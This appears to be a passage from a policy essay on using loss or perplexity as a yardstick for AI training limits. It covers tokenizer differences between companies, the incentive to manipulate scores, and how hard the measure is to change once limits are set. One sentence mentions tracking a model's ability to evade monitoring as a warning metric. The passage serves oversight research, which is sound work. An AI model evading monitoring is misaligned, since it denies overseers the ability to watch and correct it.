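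Scores from different companies are not directly comparable either. Davidmanheim (2026) points out in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* that Anthropic splits text into more tokens per word than OpenAI does. Suppose two equally good models read the same 100 words, and the logarithms in the formula add up to −130 for each. A model that splits the passage into 130 tokens has a loss of 1.0, while one that splits it into 195 has a loss of 0.67 and appears to have passed a limit that the first is far from reaching. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove this problem if the companies also used the same test text.

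Arthur's model suggests another reason to care about the choice of yardstick, though this is an inference from the model, not an argument taken from either company. A yardstick becomes more useful as more companies publish it, because each new set of scores gives the others something to compare with. Rules and contracts may then refer to it. Perplexity already has a small lead, with curves from two leading companies. It differs from Arthur's technologies in that wide adoption could make it less accurate as well as easier to use, because companies gain more by manipulating a score when more depends on it.

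Besides loss, Kaplan wants to track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Publishing all of them would take little effort and would keep the alternatives in use until someone can compare how well each gives warning of dangerous abilities. The companies would still have to agree on how to measure them, and the last two are much harder to measure than loss.

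Before the first limit is set, changing the measure takes little more than recalculating some scores. Afterwards, a change would put some companies' models over the limit and leave others further below it, and the companies that stood to lose would have a strong reason to oppose it.
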